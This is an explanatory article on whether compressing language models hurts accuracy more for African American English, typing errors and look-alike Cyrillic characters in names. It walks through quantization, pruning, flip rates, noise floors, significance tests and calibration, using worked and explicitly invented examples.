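# How compressed language models handle English dialects, typing errors and look-alike characters in names

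## Compressed models and the three ways text can vary

A language model is a program that predicts text, and the largest ones need more memory than a phone or a small company's server has. Developers therefore compress them by storing their numbers with less precision, removing some of the numbers, or training a smaller model to imitate the large one. They usually test the compressed model on questions in edited standard English, although its users also write in other ways.

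Suppose someone sends a question about a relative to a clinic's automated assistant. The same question can arrive in four forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | Anna is at the clinic. Can she eat before the blood test? |
| African American English | Anna at the clinic. Can she eat before the blood test? |
| Typing errors | Anna is at the clinc. Can she eat beofre the blood test? |
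| Look-alike character | Annа is at the clinic. Can she eat before the blood test? |

All four mean the same thing to a person, but the computer receives four different strings. The last looks identical to the first, but its name ends in a Cyrillic а instead of a Latin a. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point, which is U+0061 for Latin a and U+0430 for Cyrillic а. In UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, the Latin letter takes up one byte and the Cyrillic letter two, so the last string is one byte longer than the first.

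### How text becomes tokens

Most language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the row of values where its calculations begin. Vocabularies vary widely in size. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, with vocabularies from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

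The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes or characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as single tokens, while the tokenizer has to build rare spellings from smaller pieces.

The word "doctor" is a single token for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.2. When Altıntaş and colleagues swapped its last two letters, GPT-4o's tokenizer split "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's split it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The token "do" has no particular connection with medicine. Which spellings are rare depends on the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. A tokenizer built from web pages, where "teh" is a common typo, may well have "teh" as a single token.

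Dialect spellings can also be split into more tokens. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "building", which can be one token, while "buildin'" becomes three. Across several current tokenizers, tweets in African American English took on average about seven more tokens per hundred words than the same tweets rewritten in standard American English. But Indian and Singaporean English versions of a text took fewer tokens than the standard version, as one would expect when a dialect leaves out articles and other small words.

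Splitting words into several tokens does some harm, and *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better when every word in the input is a single token. But a model can often put the pieces back together, as Kaplan, Oren and colleagues showed in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). A model calculates in successive stages called layers. In the first layers, information from a word's earlier pieces moves to its last piece, and weights in the following layers then supply a representation of the whole word. When the researchers split one-token words into several tokens, the last piece matched the original word more than 80% of the time at the best layer of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion weights. When they split the words by adding typing errors, the figure was about 40%.

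Token counts also don't account for some failures. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in the question of how many days a week has. Both words are single tokens, but six of the fourteen models answered incorrectly. Yang forced nine models to take their input character by character, which removes the uneven splitting into tokens. The accuracy gap between standard and African American English widened in five models and narrowed in four. A good part of the gap therefore comes from the weights, which most compression alters.

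### What compression makes smaller

A system that handles text can shrink at least the model's weights, the embeddings it uses to compare texts, and the input text. Here, "compressed model" means only a model whose weights have been shrunk, since shrinking the embeddings or the input text leaves the weights unchanged.

A typical model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists quantization, pruning and distillation as the most common ways to compress them.

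Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so the method picks a step size for a group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest step. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, dividing by 7 gives a step of 0.10. A weight of 0.337 is then 3.37 steps, which rounds to 3. The file stores the 3 as the bits 0011, and when the model runs, it multiplies 3 by 0.10 and uses 0.30 in place of 0.337. With 8 bits, the largest weight is stored as 127, the step shrinks to about 0.0055, and the same weight comes back as 0.336. Rounding changes small weights most in proportion to their size. At 4 bits, a weight of 0.04 rounds to zero.

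*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that storing a 16-bit model in 8 bits halves its size and storing it in 4 bits cuts it by 75%. At 4 bits, a model with seven billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Developers can round the weights during or after training, and rounding during training can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). Two widely used methods that round after training, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter. Xu and colleagues used 128 samples. If the sample text contains only edited standard English, it gives no information about weights that matter mainly for other kinds of text.

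Pruning deletes parts of a trained model, which may be single weights, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) or whole layers. A pruning method scores each part for importance and removes those with the lowest scores. The simplest score is a weight's absolute value. For example, a rule that keeps two of every four weights would turn 0.337, −0.04, 0.52 and 0.09 into 0.337, 0, 0.52 and 0.

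Published findings differ on how many weights a developer can safely remove. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* says the SparseGPT method can delete up to 90% of the weights with minimal loss of accuracy. But when Xu and colleagues tried SparseGPT and three other methods on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2, all four significantly worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, once 30% of the weights had been removed.

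Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the right answer alone. If the teacher assigns 70% to "clinic", 25% to "hospital" and almost nothing to "bakery", the student learns that "hospital" was also plausible. The student has its own weights, and the teacher serves as the full model in any comparison. The choice of training text matters too, because a student that never gets the teacher's outputs on dialect text cannot directly copy how the teacher handles it.

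*UniComp* (2026) compared the three methods and found that distilled models ran most efficiently but took by far the most computation to produce, while quantization offered the best overall balance. Developers also combine methods, for instance by distilling a model and then quantizing the student. Testing the quantized student measures only the combined effect, so separating the two effects requires also testing the student before quantization.

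An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a search program can compare texts by meaning. The program usually compares them by cosine similarity, ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. EmbeddingGemma, the model that Yang used, turns a text into 768 numbers and is trained so that the first 512, 256 or 128 also work as an embedding on their own. At 32 bits per number, the full list takes 3,072 bytes and the shortest takes 512 bytes. A developer can also keep all 768 numbers and store each with fewer bits. Storing only the sign of each number reduces the list to 96 bytes.

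Both methods discard detail, and varied text has a smaller margin for that loss. Yang measured an average similarity of 0.92 between tweets in African American English and their standard rewrites, well above the 0.41 for unrelated texts. But standard texts with a few letters randomly swapped scored 0.956, so the embedding placed misspelled text closer to the standard form than dialect text. In a large collection, the right document usually competes with similar texts, so a small loss of similarity can be enough to push it down the list.

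The third thing to shrink is the input. Every token takes time and memory to process, and long records or conversations run to many thousands of tokens. One method passes the text through an additional trained network that returns, say, 100 vectors for 1,000 tokens. Another draws the text as an image, which the vision part of the model converts into fewer vectors than the text had tokens. In most typefaces the Latin and the Cyrillic letter have the same shape, so the first and fourth versions of Anna's question become the same image. The misspelling "Clinc" remains in the image, but one missing letter is easy to overlook in small type.

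Software that converts an image of text into characters has to guess the alphabet. Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, studied this problem in scanned Uzbek reports, which often mix Cyrillic and Latin on the same page. In 5,204 lines, they found 359 cases in which the recognition software had returned letters from the wrong alphabet. These errors were almost five times as dense on mixed pages as on pages in a single alphabet.

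### Dialect, typing error and look-alike character

Of the four versions of Anna's question, the one with "clinc" is missing a letter by mistake, while the one with "Anna at the clinic" leaves out "is", as African American English allows. Speakers of the dialect can leave out "is" roughly where standard English lets them shorten it, as in "Anna's at the clinic". Neither is possible at the end of "I know where Anna is". Speakers who follow this rule are as consistent as those who follow the standard one.

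Linguists have long agreed that dialects follow systematic rules. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise African American English, the dialect many of its pupils spoke, and to take it into account when teaching standard English. A public quarrel followed. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described the dialect as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and called the label "broken English" incorrect and demeaning. The society added that the line between a language and a dialect is more often social and political than linguistic.

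Typing errors follow no grammar. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, sort them into insertions, deletions, substitutions and changes of order. "Clinc" is a deletion and "beofre" a change of order. They do have statistical regularities, since fingers tend to land on neighbouring keys, but a writer who types "beofre" once will probably type "before" the next time and would correct the error if they noticed it.

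It is not always possible to tell from the text alone whether a variation is dialect or a mistake. "Anna at the clinic" could be dialect, or it could come from a writer of standard English who skipped a word. Test builders therefore need speakers of the dialect to write or check dialect items, and cannot produce them by randomly deleting words from standard sentences. A single score for "noisy input" is also hard to interpret if it mixes dialect with misspellings. A poor result on misspellings may call for a spelling corrector, but the same corrector may rewrite what a dialect writer meant to say.

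Unlike dialect and typing errors, look-alike characters go unnoticed by the reader. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of "paypal" with a Cyrillic а among its Latin letters. Many people can't tell this string from the real name, although any program can. Unicode calls these characters "confusables", and the standard includes a procedure, the skeleton, for detecting strings that contain them.

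That document is about security, and a forged company name is the obvious example of deliberate use. Other people use look-alikes with no wish to deceive, and *Data interference* (2025) reports that they are widespread on social media as a kind of typeface. Many more cases are accidents. Altıntaş and colleagues mention encoding errors and text copied between systems, and people who work with two alphabets mix them up at the keyboard. *A research of invisible errors in bibliographic data input* (Petrenko, 2021) examined catalogue data from 141 public libraries in Kyiv and found Latin letters in Cyrillic text, and Cyrillic letters in Latin text, in the title, author and publisher fields. The errors made hundreds of book records harder to find.

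For a person's name, accidental look-alike characters matter most. A clerk may have typed Anna's name on a keyboard set to the other alphabet, or a scanner may have misread a letter, and Anna has no way to notice. A system also can't simply treat mixed alphabets as a sign of fraud, because mixed strings are ordinary in Uzbek text, as Ochilov and colleagues point out.

### Does compression cost more on varied text?

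Full models already lose accuracy on all three kinds of variation. What a developer needs to know before replacing a full model with a compressed one is whether compression takes more from people who write in these ways than from people who write standard English. The answer takes four scores on parallel items, which ask the same thing in standard and in varied form:

extra loss = (compressed, standard − compressed, varied) − (full, standard − full, varied)

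Suppose the full model answers 90% of the standard items and 80% of the dialect items correctly, and the compressed model 87% and 74%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 13, so the extra loss is 3 points. If the compressed model scored 87% and 77%, the extra loss would be zero, but dialect writers would still get less accurate answers. The gap can also shrink because the model gets much worse on both sets, as it would with scores of 60% and 58%. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured toxic output, because one heavily pruned model's score fell almost to zero only when its output was no longer language. Averages can also stay level while many individual answers change, so testers measure the flip rate, the share of items on which the two models disagree.

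Compression might be expected to cause an extra loss because recovering a word from its fragments depends on particular weights, and rounding or deleting weights could damage that recovery before it damages the handling of common words. Smaller models handle misspellings worse. Tsuji and colleagues took definitions from which each model could name the right word and added one typing error. Google's Gemma 2 then kept 86% of its correct answers in the version with 2 billion weights, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. This may not carry over to compressed models, since a small model has fewer weights, while a quantized model still has all its weights except those that rounded to zero. Size may also matter less than the Gemma figures suggest. Altıntaş and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights and found average relative losses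 on varied text of 26%, 26% and 22%.

The early direct evidence on dialect suggests otherwise. Xu and colleagues compressed Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 further trained to follow instructions, and concluded that the compressed models had largely the same dialect bias as the full ones. Both models date from 2023, however, and compression can change the answers particular writers get even if the average bias stays the same.

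## Comparing a model with its compressed version

The result for Llama-2 and Tülu-2 may not hold for another model or compression method. A clinic that plans to install a compressed model therefore has to run its own comparison, and most of the work is preparing the test items. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers and write each one in both forms, the standard one and the varied one. Keep the answer options, their order and the surrounding instructions identical.
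2. Load the full model and the compressed model in the same software on the same machine, with the same settings.
3. Run both models on both forms. Store every answer together with the probability that the model gave it.
4. Restart the software and repeat all four runs, to find out how many answers change when the weights stay the same.
5. Mark the answers right or wrong and enter the four scores in a table.

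The following table comes from an invented test of 1,000 questions, each written in both standard American English and African American English.

| | Standard | Dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Compressed model | 89% | 80% | 9 points |
| Lost to compression | 1 point | 4 points | 3 points |

The dialect gap, the standard score minus the dialect score, is 6 points for the full model and 9 for the compressed one, so the extra loss is 3 points. The bottom row gives the same result, since compression lowered the standard score by 1 point and the dialect score by 4. The noise gap is calculated the same way, with typing errors or look-alike characters in place of dialect.

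Of the 9 points, 6 were there before compression. The other 3 came from compression, and a gentler method might win them back.

### Counting changed answers

In the invented test, comparing the answers one by one gives these counts:

| Full model → compressed model | Standard | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| right → right | 875 | 775 |
| right → wrong | 25 | 65 |
| wrong → right | 15 | 25 |
| wrong → wrong | 85 | 135 |

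On the standard items, 25 + 15 = 40 answers changed between right and wrong, a flip rate of 4%. On the dialect items, 65 + 25 = 90 answers changed, a flip rate of 9%. The dialect changes were 65 new errors and 25 improvements, a net loss of 40 correct answers, or 4 points.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that a compressed language model's accuracy could stay within 2 points of the original's while 5% or more of the answers changed. The paper therefore introduced flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another. Users may care less about wrong-to-wrong changes, and in tasks with free-text answers two models rarely produce the same wrong text, so nearly every question both models got wrong would count as a change. On multiple-choice tests, including wrong-to-wrong changes would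 have raised the reported flip rates by 20 to 40%.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) and *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) count every item on which the compressed model prefers a different option, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose that 27 of the 135 dialect questions that both models got wrong received a different wrong answer after compression. The flip rate would then be 11.7% by this count and 9% by the narrower one, which leaves such changes out. *Precision on Demand* (2026) uses "flip rate" for the share of steps in a generated text at which the model's preferred next token changes. A flip rate therefore means little without its definition, and a careful tester gives both the broader and the narrower count.

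Flips and scores are linked by simple arithmetic, which Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, wrote out:

compressed score = full score + flips × (2f − 1) / N

Here N is the number of items and f is the share of flips that are improvements. On the dialect items, 25 of the 90 flips are improvements, so f is 0.28 and the score changes by 90 × (−0.44) / 1,000, or −4 points. When improvements and new errors are equally common, f is 0.5 and the score stays the same no matter how many answers change.

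Flips can also cancel out in the extra loss. A second compressed model might turn 65 right dialect answers wrong and 55 wrong ones right. It would lose 1 point on dialect, the same as on standard text, so its extra loss would be zero. But its flip rate on dialect would be 12%, three times the rate on standard text, and dialect writers would notice that the system had become less predictable for them than for everyone else.

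### How many answers change without compression

Some answers change even when the tester runs the same model twice. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the software, the chip and the other questions the machine is processing. If two answer options are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. The flip rate between two runs of the same model is called the noise floor. A flip rate under compression is evidence of an effect only if it clearly exceeds this floor.

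Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the floor on 2,400 questions with two models that choose from fixed options, one with 9 billion weights and one with 27 billion. They changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Answers changed, of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, a program for running models | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, another such program | 0 to 22 |
| Switching to a different program | 6 to 16 |
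| Processing eight questions at a time instead of one | 8 to 15 |
| Switching to another implementation of one calculation | 10 to 14 |

The largest of these is 0.92%, compared with 3.5% to 5.8% for storing the weights in 4 bits. At 8 bits the difference was much smaller, and for one version compression caused 21 flips while a restart caused 20. The change in the last row of the table is the easiest to miss, because a widely used software library chose the implementation based on which optional packages were installed, and the version in use did not report which one it had chosen. Installing an unrelated program between two test runs could therefore change a dozen answers.

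The floor also varies between versions of a model. The researchers started the 4-bit version of the larger model three times with identical settings. Two of the three comparisons between runs gave 22 changed answers and the other gave 4, so a single repeat could have understated the floor by a factor of five. They advise running the full and compressed models in the same program, restarting the compressed one more than once and reporting the largest difference. The floor can be zero in a more stable setup. Khan and Tiwari ran a 421-million-weight model six more times on one graphics card, with various batch sizes and question orders, and none of its 2,294 answers changed.

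The floor can't simply be subtracted from the flip rate, because the two effects don't add exactly. When Blagojevich and Sunderland compared an 8-bit version of the smaller model with the full model running in a different program, 47 answers changed, compared with 51 when both ran in the same program. Changing the program had evidently reversed some of the flips that compression caused. They therefore state each effect as a multiple of the floor. In a test of varied text, the tester should measure the floor on both forms of the text, since near-ties may be more common on the form that the model handles less well.

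Random sampling adds much more variation between runs of the same model. Many assistants draw each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question gets differently worded answers. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, posed 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice to the same uncompressed model with sampling on. Both answers were right or both were wrong on only 31 of the problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against turning sampling off just to get less noisy scores, because that changes the behaviour under test. Averaging several answers per question is better. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve the variance of the score.

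### Telling an effect from chance

Even a perfectly repeatable model gives uncertain results, because a different set of 1,000 questions would have produced somewhat different scores. McNemar's test is the usual check for two models that answered the same questions. It ignores the items on which both were right or both were wrong. If compression did no net harm, the remaining flips should fall in either direction like tosses of a fair coin. With b answers going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

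(b − c)² / (b + c)

By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant, which means that chance alone would produce such a value less than 5% of the time. The result is (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5 on the standard items and (65 − 25)² / 90 = 17.8 on the dialect items. With fewer than about 25 flips the formula becomes unreliable, and the exact version of the test is safer. The exact version directly calculates how often b + c coin tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the observed flips. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish model with a general one, uses this version.

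The loss on dialect is significant and the loss on standard text is not, but these two results do not establish that compression hurts dialect more. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) is a short paper about this kind of mistaken inference. If the dialect flips had been 28 and 12, for example, McNemar's test would give 6.4, which is significant, although the loss on dialect would be only 0.6 points larger than the loss on standard text. Showing that compression hurts dialect more requires a test of the difference between the two losses.

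A bootstrap gives an interval for the extra loss. The tester draws 1,000 pairs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn pair keeps all four of its results, from both models on both forms. The tester calculates the extra loss for this new list and repeats the whole procedure, for example 2,000 times, as Blagojevich and Sunderland did for their flip rates. The middle 95% of these extra losses form the interval. If flips on the two forms were unrelated in the invented test, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the extra loss of 3 points is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. If the same questions tended to flip in the same direction on both forms, the interval would be narrower.

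This precision depends on keeping the pairs whole. Treating the four scores as if they came from four separate sets of questions would give a margin of about 4.3 points either way, too wide to distinguish the extra loss from zero. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. With flip rates like these, a paired analysis would need about 4,900 pairs for a margin of 1 point.

The margin grows again if the pairs are related. Test builders often write one question in several dialects, and a model that doesn't know the answer will tend to miss every version. Miller looked at a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages each and found that the standard error, which sets the width of the interval, was 1.88 times as large once the calculation allowed for the repetition. If the 1,000 pairs were really 250 questions in four dialects and a similar factor applied, the interval would run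 from about −1 to 7 and include zero. The remedy is to draw whole questions, each with all its versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* for a French test of typing errors, where several questions could share one passage.

The insignificant result on standard text doesn't show that compression was harmless there. Kaplan's solution is to decide before the test how large a loss would matter, and to call two models equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies wholly within that limit. The 1-point loss on standard items has a 90% interval of about 0 to 2 points, so the compressed model counts as equivalent if the limit is 2.5 points. If the limit is 1 point, the test was too small to tell whether the models are equivalent.

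### Does the model know when it is unsure?

Some systems pass a question on to a person when the model's probability for its best answer falls below a threshold. This only works if the probabilities mean something, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from that. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average stated probability:

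ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose the compressed model's 1,000 dialect answers fall into only three bins:

| Average stated probability | Answers | Right | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 600 | 558 (93%) | 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 170 (68%) | 0.25 × 0.07 = 0.0175 |
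| 0.55 | 150 | 72 (48%) | 0.15 × 0.07 = 0.0105 |

The error is 0.046, or 4.6%. The model is overconfident in every bin, but the tester has to look at the bins to see this because the formula doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. As with accuracy, the tester calculates four values and finds the difference between the forms.

Compression can make a model's probabilities much less reliable while changing few of its answers. Khan and Tiwari deleted the top six of their model's 28 layers. Fewer than 1% of its answers changed on text like its training data, but the calibration error rose from 5.9% to 39.2% because the model gave much lower probabilities to answers that were still right. A system that sends questions to a person when the probability falls below a fixed threshold would have sent most of them, and no one could have predicted this from the accuracy or the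 flip rate.

Calibration error can be zero even when a model's probabilities do not separate reliable answers from doubtful ones. This would happen if a model stated 80% for every dialect answer and was right on 80% of them. Yu and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which penalises such a model. As they added more errors to the text, the Brier score got worse for all six of their models, whereas the calibration error moved in no consistent direction.

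### Perplexity and bits per character

Perplexity is a popular way to check a compressed model because it needs only text, with no questions or answer keys. The model assigns a probability to each token. A token with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 counts as 3 bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. If the full and compressed models use the same text and tokenizer, differences in token count can't distort the comparison. They can distort a comparison between standard and dialect text, because the two forms can contain different numbers of tokens.

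In an invented example, a 50-character sentence has 10 tokens and a total loss of 40 bits under the model. Its dialect version has 48 characters, 13 tokens and a total loss of 48 bits.

| | Standard | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 40 bits | 48 bits |
| Cost per token | 4.0 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Perplexity | 16 | 12.9 |
| Cost per character | 0.80 bits | 1.00 bits |

Perplexity is lower for the dialect sentence, although the model gave the sentence as a whole a much lower probability. This happens because the dialect sentence is split into more tokens. Once the model has read the first piece of a split word, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict, and they lower the average number of bits per token. The extra tokens also distort measurements of compression's effect. If compression added 5 bits to each sentence, the increase would be 0.5 bits per token on the standard form and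 0.38 on the dialect form, so compression would appear to affect the dialect less.

Bits per character avoids the problem by dividing the total cost by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text:

bits per character = −(1/C) × Σ log₂ p(token)

C is the number of characters, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the token count is known, a published perplexity converts to bits per character as log₂(perplexity) × tokens / C.

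How much this matters varies by dialect. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, counted tokens in parallel texts with Llama-2's tokenizer. The average number of tokens per word rose from 1.82 in standard Italian to 2.14 in dialect, from 1.78 to 1.88 in German, and from 5.43 to 5.46 in Arabic. Yang's counts for English, described earlier, went up for one dialect and down for others. For look-alike characters, the tester should count characters, not bytes, because a Cyrillic а takes an extra byte and would make the text seem longer than it is.

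Bits per character is also an imperfect measure. A dialect that leaves out "is" drops some very predictable characters, so its bits per character can rise even if the model handles the dialect well. With paired texts, the tester can also compare the total bits for each version, because both carry the same message.

No version of perplexity can replace benchmark questions. Dutta and colleagues point out that compression makes some tokens less probable and others more probable, and these changes can cancel out in the average. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 compressed versions of one model, using a related measure of how far each version's probabilities had moved from the original's. Across all 28, versions that had moved further scored clearly worse on benchmarks. Among the 17 closest to the original, which are the ones a developer would choose from, the measure had no relation to benchmark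 scores, and perplexity did no better.

### Where comparisons go wrong

The most common error is to test only the full model. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes this as normal practice in safety testing, where developers evaluate at full precision and rarely recheck the version that people use. The label on a compressed model can also mislead. In Ferrara's cases, labels understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Dividing the file size in bits by the number of weights gives a quick check of the label. The reverse mix-up also happens. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) based a treatment on measurements from a 5-bit version of a model, then tested it on a 16-bit version and found no effect.

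Testing a compressed model at a single bit width doesn't show where the damage begins. In Kaplan's experiments, a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits was equivalent to the full model on both English and Chinese text, to within 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. At 3 bits it lost 0.5 points on English prose and 0.9 on Chinese. Testing only at 4 bits would have suggested that compression affects the two languages equally. The damage also depends on how the weights are stored. Khan and Tiwari stored the same model in 4 bits in several ways, and this changed 76% of its answers when each table of weights shared one step size, but only 5.5% when every group of 32 weights had its own.

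Testing several versions makes false positives more likely, because one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends analysing all the models together and correcting for the number of comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections automatically and calculates how many items a simple comparison of two models needs.

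An average can hide a large loss on dialect text. If one in ten test items is in dialect, the invented example's losses of 1 point on standard English and 4 points on dialect average out to only 1.3 points. To avoid this, testers can report the worst-group score, which is the lowest accuracy or the largest extra loss in any group, next to the average. This score can exaggerate the loss when groups are small. Suppose a tester splits the 1,000 pairs evenly among five dialects and the true extra loss is 3 points in each. With only 200 pairs per dialect, random variation will typically make the largest measured loss about 6 points. The tester should therefore confirm the worst group on fresh items before drawing conclusions about that dialect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for error bars become unreliable below a few hundred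 items, which is the size of many dialect groups.

Finally, the two forms of an item may not mean the same thing. In African American English, "Anna be at the clinic" means that Anna is usually there, so it is not a dialect version of "Anna is at the clinic". If the question depends on where she is now, the answer key is wrong for the dialect form. Faulty rewrites like this lower both models' dialect scores and so inflate the dialect gap. Much of this error cancels in the extra loss, but not all of it, because the two models may fail on different faulty items.

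Typing errors can do the same damage when they change a number or turn one word into another, as with "week" and "weak". Yu and colleagues left numbers and the words a question was about unchanged, and excluded edits on a list of known collisions. Two language models then checked all 4,200 sets of items, each containing an original, a lightly altered version and a heavily altered version. Three people who knew French well reviewed 26 sets that one of the models had failed or not assessed properly, along with 210 others chosen at random. The researchers then replaced four sets.

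## Which answers compression changes first

Compression changes some answers much sooner than others, even on a test written entirely in edited standard English. Most of the changes don't appear if the test contains only questions like those the model trained on. Khan and Tiwari measured this on Laya, the 421-million-weight model whose answers never changed between repeated runs.

Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, such as "billing", "technical" and "other" for a customer's complaint. It returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text. Khan and Tiwari trained it further on 2,818 invented cases, then compared dozens of compressed versions with the full model, which uses 32 bits per weight.

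The test data included 1,494 synthetic items written by a larger language model and 800 multiple-choice questions from public benchmarks. Of the synthetic items, 1,221 had the same option names as the training cases. The other 273 were about personnel matters and had twelve option names that never occurred in training. The benchmark questions differed from the training cases in topic, style and task.

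### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The flip rates below use the broader count, which includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

| Compression | Familiar items (1,221) | New option names (273) | Public benchmarks (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers (bf16 format) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| 8-bit rounding, one step size per output channel | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 6-bit rounding in groups of 32 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
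| 4-bit rounding in groups of 32 | 4.3% | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Top six of 28 layers deleted | 0.9% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Top eight of 28 layers deleted | 2.5% | 2.2% | 24.2% |

Deleting six layers changed one answer in eleven on the public benchmarks, but a developer who tested only on familiar items would conclude that it had almost no effect. In all 35 compressed versions that changed any familiar answers, the share of answers that changed was at least as high on the benchmarks as on the familiar items, and typically about four times as high. New option names alone had no such consistent effect, since the share on the personnel questions matched or exceeded the familiar share in only 17 of the 35.

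Even 16-bit storage changed some benchmark answers. The bf16 format, which keeps fewer digits of each number in exchange for a wider range, changed 18. The other common 16-bit format, fp16, changed one.

Of the 171 benchmark answers that 4-bit rounding changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by half a point. The full model had little accuracy to lose, since it was right on only 37% of the benchmark's questions, where guessing gives 25%. The result shows that answers become unstable on unfamiliar questions, but not how much accuracy a compressed model would lose on unfamiliar questions that the full model handles well.

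One group of the synthetic items, 478 texts in several languages or a mixture of languages, is closer to dialect. With 4-bit rounding and one step size per output channel, the flip rate on these texts was 6.1 points higher than on the rest. With a separate step size for every 32 weights, the difference was 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. A developer may therefore be able to reduce uneven damage by using more step sizes at the same number of bits per weight.

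### Why near-ties flip first

Suppose the clinic's assistant must choose between "no" and "yes" on two questions. The margin is the natural logarithm of the more probable option's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other's, so it is zero when the two are tied. Compression moves the margin by 0.5 towards "yes" on both questions.

| | Full model, no / yes | Margin before | Margin after | Compressed model, no / yes |
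|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question | 95% / 5% | 2.94 | 2.44 | 92% / 8% |
| Near-tie | 55% / 45% | 0.20 | −0.30 | 43% / 57% |

The disturbance is the same, but only the near-tie gets a different answer. In practice the size and direction of the shift vary from item to item. If the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where m is the full model's margin, σ is the typical size of the shift (its standard deviation), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With σ at 0.5, the near-tie flips 34% of the time and the clear question less than once in a hundred million.

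Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score candidate answers so that a program can pick the better one. Storing the weights in 4 bits changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of 2,985 such choices, depending on the model and the method. In every setting, at least 89% of the changed choices had a margin of less than twice σ. The formula overestimated the total number of changes in all 30 of these settings, usually by 20 to 45%. For models that answer with the text "A" or "B", it sometimes underestimated the number, at worst predicting 23.6% when the real rate was 37.6%. The formula is therefore better at predicting which answers are at risk than how many will change.

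In one family of reward models, the smaller models made more choices that rounding error could change. The share of choices with margins under 2σ fell from 24.9% at 600 million weights to 7.0% at 8 billion.

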